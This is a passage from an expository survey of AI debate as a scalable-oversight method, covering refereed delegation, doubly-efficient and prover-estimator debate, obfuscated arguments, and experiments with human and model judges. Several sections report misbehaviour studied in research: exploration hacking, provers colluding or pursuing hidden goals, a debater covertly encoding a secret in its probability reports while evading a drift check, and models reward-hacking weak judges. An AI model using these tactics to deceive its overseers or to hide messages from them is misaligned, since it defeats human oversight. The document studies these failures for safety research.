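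A prover with a goal other than winning can defeat the protocol without breaking any rule. In the last game of the first table, A might set y to true on purpose to make V accept the false claim, and V would see the same moves as if A had blundered. Zero-sum rewards are meant to prevent this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but warned that the two could then collude on lies that sound consistent, since there is no independent measure of honesty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models provers with an additional hidden objective, such as moving V's beliefs towards a particular target.

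Even a system that receives only zero-sum rewards might not learn to maximise them. Buhl and colleagues describe exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain winning arguments during training so that training won't reinforce them. They had some ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. In 2025 they judged that debate could not yet support a strong argument that an AI system is safe.

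The last step is easy when V only has to evaluate a formula or check a gate, but it may be the weakest part of the protocol when the judges are human. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle that V can query. Debate still works in this setting, but IP = PSPACE can fail. If the oracle's answers are wrong, the winning prover may be wrong too. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and suggest using several judges or training them.

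V needs more than a low average error rate, because the provers choose which step V judges and can steer the debate towards steps it tends to misjudge. In the MNIST experiment, the judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the liar's successes were concentrated on passing off other digits as 8s and 9s.

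## Debate when the honest side has limited computing power

A TQBF debate with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible games, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Every known method takes exponential time on some such formulas, so a theorem about provers with unlimited computing power doesn't describe any system that anyone could build. Such a theorem also doesn't show whether lying gets easier when both sides have limited computing power.

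In their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the honest prover be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They achieve this by restricting debate to the results of computations that the honest prover can carry out. Researchers in cloud computing had already found a simple way to settle disputes about such results.

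### Twenty questions about a million steps

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) introduced refereed delegation, in which a client sends the same program and input to several servers. If the outputs differ, the client looks for a single step on which two servers disagree and carries out that step itself.

Suppose the program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one per step. Alice's server returns 500,000,500,000 and Bob's returns 500,000,500,009. (This sum has a formula, but most programs have no such shortcut.) Both servers started from 0, so they agree before the first step and disagree after the last. The client asks each for its running total after 500,000 steps. If the totals match, it asks next about step 750,000, and otherwise about step 250,000. It keeps halving the stretch between a point where the servers agree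 and a later one where they disagree. Here are six of the twenty questions.

| question | steps completed | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 125,000,250,000 | 125,000,250,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | 281,250,375,000 | 281,250,375,009 |
| 3 | 625,000 | 195,312,812,500 | 195,312,812,509 |
| 4 | 562,500 | 158,203,406,250 | 158,203,406,250 |
| 17 | 618,033 | 190,982,703,561 | 190,982,703,561 |
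| 20 | 618,034 | 190,983,321,595 | 190,983,321,604 |

The client now adds 618,034 to 190,982,703,561 and gets Alice's total. Bob's server had added 618,043, with two digits swapped. Twenty questions are enough for a million steps because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A billion steps would take thirty questions.

Bob can't avoid detection by making up other intermediate totals. Alice's totals are all correct, so Bob's total is correct wherever it matches hers. The search must therefore end at a step where Bob's server starts with the correct total and produces a wrong one. Alice only has to run the program and store or recompute the intermediate totals.

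In a real program, the servers must compare the whole contents of memory instead of one number. To keep the messages short, each server sends a hash of its memory, computed by a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. At the end, a server reveals only the memory cells that the disputed step uses, with a short proof that they match the hash. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the client's work then grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory. Hashing weakens the guarantee because a cheater with unlimited computing power could find two memories with the same hash. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) also gives a one-round protocol that doesn't depend on hashing, but it works only for computations that parallel machines can do very quickly.

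The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, even if all the others work together. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used this in *VerSum* to let small devices check computations over the entire Bitcoin transaction log. If every server is dishonest, the client may catch all but one and then accept the last one's wrong answer, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues point out in *Verde* (2025).

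*Verde* applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. The client first finds the training step at which two servers diverge, then the single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the network. But two honest servers may get different results, because graphics processors add numbers in different orders and round as they go. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The client could therefore blame an honest server. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order, which made a language model with a billion parameters take about 60% longer to run on one common processor.

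Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) report in *Refereed Learning* that one refereed delegation protocol is in commercial use. They note that known protocols cover only fully specified, deterministic computations on inputs that the client can read in full. Human judgement is harder to use in these protocols because two people may answer the same question differently, and software cannot remove that disagreement.

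### Programs that ask for human judgement

In doubly-efficient debate, the program M may be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps ask for a human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model these judgements as an oracle that answers each question with 0 or 1. Alice claims that M outputs "yes", and Bob disputes it. Their definition has two conditions:

- If the answer is yes, Alice's honest strategy wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does and however much he computes.
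- If the answer is no, Bob's honest strategy keeps Alice's chance of winning down to at most s, whatever she does and however much she computes.

Here c is greater than 1/2 and s is less than 1/2. Both honest strategies must run in polynomial time, and V must do far less work than it would take to run M.

The provers may also query the oracle, which for an AI system means predicting what people would say. Only V's queries go to actual people, so the amount of human work in training depends only on those queries. If a model drafts a long contract, for example, a person might judge one disputed passage instead of reading the whole document.

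Suppose first that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and that M takes T steps and uses S cells of memory. Alice and Bob can then use the midpoint method from the TQBF reduction. Alice repeatedly gives M's memory state at the midpoint, and Bob chooses which half to dispute, until one step remains. V checks that step with at most a constant number of oracle queries. Alice sends about log₂ T full memory states instead of hashes, so the guarantee holds even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. V's time is of order S log T, and each honest prover's time is of order T log T, a factor of about log T more than running M.

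With cross-examination, V's running time is of order l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle, and no longer depends on the memory M uses.

### A debate about probabilities

Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. If three quarters of raters would see such a flaw in a particular study, neither "flawed" nor "sound" is a wrong answer, so Bob can't point to either as an error. But if Alice may choose the answer, she can exclude every borderline study that goes against her conclusion.

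Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by making Alice commit to a probability before chance picks the answer. Each step of M produces one bit, and the debate goes through the steps in order:

1. Alice states the probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. The two sides jointly choose a random number. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the provers add the two and drop the whole part.
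3. The bit is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it by challenging p̂.

If Bob challenges, V asks many raters the question and compares p̂ with the share who answer 1. Alice loses if the difference is too large and wins otherwise. If Bob never challenges, the last bit is M's output and decides the debate.

For the study, Alice might state 0.75 as the probability that a rater sees a clear flaw. If the copies supply 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole part gives the random number 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the bit is 1 and the review excludes the study. The random number is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one side chooses at random, because adding a fixed number and dropping the whole part only shifts the values around the range, wrapping from 1 back to 0. A cheater can therefore influence the bit only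 by stating a false probability.

V must allow for some error, since all the parties estimate probabilities from samples. The protocol sets the margins with a number d, whose value depends on M:

- An honest Alice's estimate is very likely within 1/(8d) of the true probability, and so is V's. The two then differ by less than 1/(4d), and V rejects only differences of at least that size, so an unfounded challenge fails.
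- An honest Bob challenges when his own estimate differs from p̂ by at least 1/(2d). His estimate is also very likely within 1/(8d), so p̂ must be off by more than 3/(8d). V's estimate then differs from p̂ by more than 1/(4d), and Alice loses.

Alice can still misstate her probabilities slightly without provoking a challenge. If she is off by 5/(8d) or more, an honest Bob will almost certainly notice.

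### Why small errors must stay small

A tiny error in each probability can change the result completely if M has many steps. Here is the effect of shifting every probability by one percentage point in three programs that each involve 10,000 human judgements.

| when the program says "yes" | starting probability of each "yes" judgement | chance that the program says "yes" | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| one judgement, picked at random, is "yes" | 50% | changes by 1 point | 1 |
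| more than half of the judgements are "yes" | 50% | rises from about 50% to about 98% | about 80 |
| every judgement is "yes" | 100% | falls from 100% to almost 0 | about 10,000 |

The number K in the last column measures how sensitive a program is. M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input,

|P(M says "yes" with O) − P(M says "yes" with O′)| ≤ K · δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering 1 to any question. K is never more than about T, the number of steps. In the third program, a shift of only 0.01 points already lowers the chance of "yes" from 100% to about 37%. Bob would have no hope of detecting so small a shift at any one step.

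The protocol therefore sets d to 150K, rounded up. If Bob doesn't challenge, all of Alice's errors are below 1/d, so together they change the chance of "yes" by at most K/d, or 1/150. M itself gives the right answer with probability above 2/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is yes, and that an honest Bob limits her chance of winning to at most 2/5 when it is no. They also checked a version of this theorem in Lean. Taking the majority result of 700 such debates brings the chance of error below one in a million.

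V makes on the order of K² queries, regardless of T. K is squared because estimating a probability ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many samples. An honest prover needs time on the order of K²T log T because it has to sample its own predictions at every step.

The protocol's constants are large. V takes 192d² ln 100 samples, which is about 20 million human answers to settle one challenge when K is 1. Using Hoeffding's inequality would reduce this to 3.3 million with the same margins, but V could run any of the three programs itself with only 10,000 judgements. Even with small constants, the protocol would save work only when K grows more slowly than √T. It wouldn't save work for the majority vote, where K is about 0.8√T. The theorem shows that the amount of human work need not grow with the length of the argument, but the amount it requires is impractical. It also requires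 someone to know that K is small for the instructions in question, which the protocol doesn't test.

### What the honest side can defend

An honest prover can also defend some answers that it couldn't have found on demand. In another version of the protocol, Alice first writes down a witness, a certificate that may take many human judgements to check. She and Bob then debate the program that checks it. The time Alice spent finding the witness doesn't count toward her computing limit. In the caffeine example, the researcher could ask only the question, and Alice's witness would be a plan for the review with a justification of each part. If the witness is bad, Bob only has to find a mistake in that check, not show that no better witness exists.

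Without a witness, a debate between polynomial-time provers can settle only questions that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with access to the same judgements can also settle. As with a single prover, the algorithm could simulate the honest strategies and V, then adopt V's ruling.

For UNSAT, giving Alice a witness doesn't help in general. If it did, the same simulation would check her witness against Bob's honest strategy, and every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate that a coin-tossing checker could verify. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. If the formula has a solution, Bob must find one to refute Alice's false claim. In a TQBF game, a prover may have no short certificate for either answer.

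However, the efficiency bounds for deterministic judgement hold for any T, so the honest side can use long computations that someone has already finished. Suppose Alice holds a resolution refutation with a trillion clauses. Bob has to go through it once, but V only has to compare one disputed clause with the two it came from. Unlike the honest prover in the sum-check protocol, Alice doesn't have to count anything; for x ∧ ¬x ∧ H, a single resolution step derives the empty clause. If the only method is to try every assignment, both provers still need about 2ⁿ steps.

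*Refereed Learning* shows that even an ordinary-looking task can be too hard for polynomial-time provers. The client wants the more accurate of two predictive models, but will accept one whose error rate exceeds the better model's by at most, say, 1% of that rate. If one model is perfect, 1% of its error rate is zero, so the client must reject a rival that errs on even one of the 2ᵈ inputs, where d is now the input's length in bits. Finding such an input can be as hard as finding a satisfying assignment. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that a general protocol for this task would solve 3-SAT, so its honest provers can't all run in polynomial time unless 3-SAT is easy. If the client also tolerates a small fixed amount of error on top of the 1%, a modest random sample is enough to choose a model.

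Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle AI systems that reach conclusions by computations no person could follow, even with time to read every step. Such a computation may take only polynomial time and still have no transcript that a human judge can check. They also assume that the provers can predict human answers very accurately, and ask whether approximate predictions would be enough.

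### Winning while conveying something else

The honest side has some freedom in how it wins a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) studies a debater that uses this freedom to convey information unrelated to the verdict. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can show that it is by choosing, among equally sound pieces of evidence, the ones that also suggest neglected maintenance. V then reaches the right verdict but also receives information about maintenance, which nobody asked about.

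A correct answer to a search problem can carry a message. Suppose Alice must find any marked entry in a long list that has marked entries in both halves. She looks mostly in the first half if a secret bit is 0 and mostly in the second if it is 1. Every entry she returns is a correct answer, but its position is evidence about the secret bit.

In the debate about probabilities, V's margin for error also lets Alice shift her estimates according to a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1. At each step, she estimates the true probability honestly, then adds Δ if Q is +1 and subtracts Δ if Q is −1. If Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that M outputs "yes".

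The information builds up over the debate. If h is the number of bits of uncertainty about Q at the start, the amount that V's record reveals is at least a constant times

h · min(1, Δ²T).

The square arises because it takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + Δ from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 − Δ. V doesn't need to see Alice's stated probabilities, because the bits drawn from them contain the information it needs. The theorem assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%.

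This particular leak is slow. When K is 1, d is 150 and Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until the debate has run for about 5.8 million steps. Arguments in ordinary language, like those about the bridge, probably leave a debater much more freedom, but the theorem doesn't measure that freedom. It measures only how much someone could infer from the record. V may miss or misread the signal, while another system that knows the code could later decode it from the transcript.

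As a partial remedy, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives Bob a second kind of challenge. He may claim that Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. V then samples the oracle at each of those steps and averages the signed differences between the samples and Alice's probabilities. Random errors partly cancel, so their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, but a constant bias doesn't shrink. By the protocol's theorem, an honest Alice still wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice who biases every report by at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150.

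To detect a bias of 1/(16d), the check's window must cover 256 steps. With the protocol's constants and K equal to 1, V would need about 11 billion samples instead of 20 million. A window covering the whole debate would keep Δ²T below 1/d², but V would then have to check every step, which debate was supposed to avoid.

A slightly cleverer Alice could also avoid detection by reversing the direction of her shading at every step, in a pattern the intended reader knows. The deviations would then cancel within each window, but every step would still reveal as much as before.

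## False arguments whose flaw cannot be found

The doubly-efficient protocols need an honest prover that can carry out the whole disputed computation. But even when an AI system reaches an answer quickly, a version of its reasoning that people could check may be too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives this gap as the reason for recursive debate. One side splits a claim into subclaims, the debaters pick one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge what remains. An honest opponent therefore has to know at every split which subclaim is wrong.

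Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie therefore holds only if someone who can see that a conclusion is false can also find the error that led to it.

### Physics questions before lay judges

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people played the debaters. Researchers and contractors defended right and wrong answers to physics problems, on topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string, before judges who knew less physics. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

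Dishonest debaters at first won by dodging questions, or by using vague words and deciding later what they had meant. New rules dealt with this by requiring debaters to state explicit claims and objections, and by carrying one disputed claim into the next round. In Barnes and Christiano's version of cross-examination, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for an earlier copy of the opponent.

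The rules didn't stop another tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument with a few wrong steps that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is false. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim and that it implies the answer, then defends both assertions in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They supported this with worked examples rather than a win rate.

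In these cases, the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false from separate reasoning, which may rest on experience and shortcuts that have no counterpart in the opponent's argument. The best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments, each less than half finished at about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

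### An argument with one false step

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob can refute this without finding a divisor. If N is a prime greater than 2, then 2ᴺ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, but 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ leaves remainder 2,274 when divided by 8,051.

Alice replies that 8,051 is not divisible by 2, by 3, or by any other whole number up to 89. Since every composite number has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90 here, she concludes that 8,051 is prime. Her argument has 88 steps, and the only false one concerns 83, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. A judge who picks a step at random has a 99% chance of picking a true one.

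With a number this small, Bob can try all the divisors. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Alice's argument now has about 10³⁰⁸ steps, again with a single false one. Bob can still compute the remainder quickly, so he knows that her conclusion is false. But if the debate keeps halving the range of possible divisors, he has to guess the right half about a thousand times in a row. A judge who checked a billion random steps would find the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁹⁹.

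With almost no effort, Alice has turned the easy question of whether a number is prime into the hard problem of factoring it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that the proof behind the primality test is short and that anyone who understands it would spot a mistake, whereas nobody should expect to spot a hidden divisor. They also give a construction in formal logic that doesn't depend on factoring. To defend a false claim X, pick a statement B that neither debater can settle, and assert that

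B ⇒ X, and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X.

Together these imply X. If B is true, only the first assertion is false, and if B is false, only the second is. One can then defend each assertion in the same way, with a new statement in place of B. A true assertion splits into two true ones, so the number of errors never grows. After twenty rounds there are 1,048,576 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

Few judges would trust an argument of this form. The physics arguments are more worrying because they looked like ordinary reasoning, and honest arguments could be just as long and depend on as many steps.

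Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what is in MA, the class of problems with short Merlin–Arthur proofs, instead of everything in PSPACE. Under that limit, debate can be trusted if the debaters could write out the whole argument, or if a false conclusion would require so many errors that random checks would find one. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety argument based on debate still needs, among other things, a solution to this problem.

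### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced prover-estimator debate, which moves the job of finding an error from Bob to Alice. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice gains if she can tell where his probabilities are wrong.

The debate starts with Alice answering the question and Bob giving a probability that the claim is true. Chance draws "true" or "false" with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small payment if the result matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

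1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims, with a rule for working out the claim from them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all the combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. Chance draws one combination from Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a 1 or a 0 for the claim. If Alice said "too low", she receives this number minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount.
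5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

The payment in step 4 averages zero if Bob's new probabilities agree with his old one. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the draw. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

If Alice splits a false claim into three subclaims, all of which have to be true, and does the same for twelve rounds, there are 531,441 possible final claims. In this example, one of them is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives the main claim probability 0 and says that exactly one of the three subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is then true with probability 2/3, which rises to 8/9 at the next level and 531,440/531,441 at the last.

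If Alice says that this last figure is too low, she is nearly always right, but wins only 1/531,441. In the rare case that she has landed on the false claim, she loses 531,440/531,441. Her average gain is exactly zero, and she also misses the small payment she would have earned at the start by admitting that the claim is false, so Bob defeats the obfuscated argument without finding the error.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

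A true argument can also fail in this game. If a claim depends on many subclaims, Bob can make it look doubtful by slightly lowering the probability of each one, without moving any single probability far from the truth. The protocol's guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every split, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

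The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. If Bob's probability for a claim is off by ε, then either his next probabilities are inconsistent with it or at least one subclaim's probability is off by ε/ρ. Alice picks the subclaim with the largest error, where the stake is ρ times higher, so the amount she can win doesn't shrink. In the last round the human judge supplies the correct answer, and Bob loses more overall than he gained by misstating the main claim.

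With d rounds, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. For twelve rounds in which all three subclaims are true at every split, this means she earns at least 1/ρ¹³ on average.

| rule for the claim | ρ | what an honest Alice is sure to earn on average |
|---|---|---|
| all three subclaims must be true | 3 | about 1/1,600,000 |
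| two true subclaims are enough | 1.5 | about 1/195 |

With the first rule, the protocol needs on the order of half a million debates to catch one error, which is no better than following random paths through the argument. With the second rule, a few hundred debates give a useful training signal.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to her probability of answering correctly times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. This holds whether or not her argument is stable. If she has to fix her strategy before Bob plays his best reply, she does best by answering almost every question correctly, provided she knows stable arguments for the true answers.

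The original proof defined stability through conditional probabilities, but Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the main theorem didn't follow. The July 2026 version uses the definition above.

### What remains unsolved

The proof guarantees only that a suitable Bob exists, and he may need far more computation than Alice. His computation can exceed hers by a factor that grows with 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The factor also grows as the square of the precision he needs, which must be finer than Alice's small reward. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody can run that procedure without already having the true answers, so training would have to find him in some other way.

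Mathematical proofs are typical unstable arguments, because a single bad step spoils the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate and using their protocol for the rest. Empirical claims are more promising, because several independent pieces of evidence can support the same conclusion. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) points out that somebody must then judge whether the evidence is independent.

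In a comment on that post, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the 2020 examples. The difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both leaves true conclusions without support. That criticism seems right, and Irving agreed with much of it, but rejecting a true answer is often less dangerous than rewarding a false one. Barnes also thought it plausible that debaters with well-organised knowledge would be hard to fool with the 2020 recipe, which would make the problem rarer in practice.

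Irving added that Bob must also know whatever Alice knows. Errors that people make consistently remain a problem too, because Alice chooses the subclaims.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models on the protocol. They used models with one, three and eight billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. The results are weak evidence for that explanation because the models were so small and the debates so shallow. The study also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

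### People as judges

Most experiments on debate test something simpler, whether a judge chooses the right answer more often after hearing both sides. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation. They do measure whether truth has an advantage when arguments are short.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the two claims, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions.

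| protocol | correct before | correct after |
|---|---|---|
| debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant. An ordinary majority vote also helped, but discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of all judgements.

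The improvement for single judges looks large partly because they started below 50%. With roughly 90 people in that condition, a final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from chance, or from the 48.8% after consultancy. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but more than four in ten judges still chose the false claim.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, compared debate with a single adviser. Debate made human judges more accurate, and made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This held even for judges with strong prior beliefs.

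Debate often helped judges more in experiments where the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates over passages from a long story didn't help human judges. The following year, Julian Michael and colleagues gave human debaters the full story and hid it from the judges, who did better with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in a similar set-up in 2024. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly with debate and 60% with no help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. In such experiments, debaters can help by quoting the relevant passage. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested tasks without hidden evidence later that year, judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone.

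### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues found no general benefit from the same debates when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models had much less room to improve than the human judges. When instructions gave the models true or false beliefs beforehand, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% but again did not improve Claude Sonnet 4.

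Carro and colleagues also let panels of model judges discuss a debate. In panels of three identical models, a judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, although the evidence for this was strong only in panels of seven.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was again consultancy, but the adviser didn't have to defend an answer it hadn't chosen. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect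 solutions.

Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. There was no gain in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pair. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

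A debater's persuasiveness also depends on whether it believes its position, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found. This helps the true side only when the debaters' beliefs are correct.

Training is a harder test than a single debate, because a model can learn over thousands of attempts what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model's verdicts as the only reward for correctness. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to make wrong solutions look right. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model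 trained with the true answers. Sustaining that accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the model learned faster how to fool it, but adding a rebuttal after the critique offset this. Extra rounds may therefore help in training, even though Elasky and colleagues saw no effect from them in single debates.

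The critic could also cheat by exploiting the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, whether or not the solution was right. In a similar experiment with easier problems, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. A false refutation can thus be easier to produce than a true one, at least before a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

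## Checking without a truthful opponent

Debate works only if the prover arguing for the truth can win, and the experiments with weak judges show that it may be unable to. A single-prover interactive proof is sound even without a truthful side. Researchers still turned to debate to oversee AI systems, because the known single-prover proofs fail when the computation depends on human judgement.

### Questions without an answer at 5 and 7

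The sum-check protocol ends with V evaluating the formula's polynomial at random numbers such as 5 and 7, where an arbitrary oracle has no value. Suppose that one part of the formula is a question to a person, O(x, y), who answers 0 or 1 for each of the four settings of x and y. V could build a polynomial from the four answers, with degree at most 1 in each variable, but its value at (5, 7) is

24·O(0,0) − 30·O(1,0) − 28·O(0,1) + 35·O(1,1),

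so V would need all four. For a question 100 bits long it would need 2¹⁰⁰ answers.

No protocol avoids the problem for every oracle. Fortnow and Sipser's argument, published in 1988, uses the claim "O answers 0 to every question of n bits", which is a coNP claim because a single question with answer 1 refutes it. If a protocol works, an honest prover can convince V when the claim is true. V runs in polynomial time, so with n = 100 it might ask O a million questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, so there is at least one, z, that V asks with probability below 10⁻²⁴. If O's answer to z is changed from 0 to 1, the claim becomes false, but a cheating prover can send the same messages as before. V will accept them almost as often, because the change affects it only if it asks z. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle defeats every verifier in this way, each at a different length n.

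A debate settles the same claim at once, because the second prover names z and V asks O about it. More generally, a TQBF game ends with every variable set to true or false, so V can evaluate a formula that contains queries to O. The theorem that debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE therefore relativises, meaning it remains true when every party and the computation itself may query the same arbitrary oracle. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, and Chen and colleagues give this as the reason researchers moved to two provers.

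In 2025 Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argued that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. An oracle can stand for a person's judgement, which can be queried but which nobody can write out as a formula. Guan and colleagues add that an oracle can also stand for the capabilities of future AI systems, which nobody knows yet.

An arbitrary oracle is a harsh test of a protocol, though, because its answers may be unrelated to one another. A person who finds one study badly designed will usually say the same of a similar study. Protocols can also restrict the computation or the prover instead of the oracle, as most of the recent single-prover protocols do.

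### When the oracle is a polynomial

Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that IP = PSPACE still holds if V may query both O and a low-degree polynomial that agrees with O on 0s and 1s. V can then ask for the polynomial's value at (5, 7) and finish the last step of the protocol. They said that a theorem that still holds under this condition "algebrises".

The honest prover in that theorem may still need exponential time. For computations that a prover can finish in polynomial time, Chen and colleagues built a version in which V queries the oracle only once. The prover uses cryptography to commit to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the program's i-th query and F(i) is the answer. It proves that the program gives the claimed output with these queries and answers. V then picks a random number u and checks that F(u) = O(G(u)).

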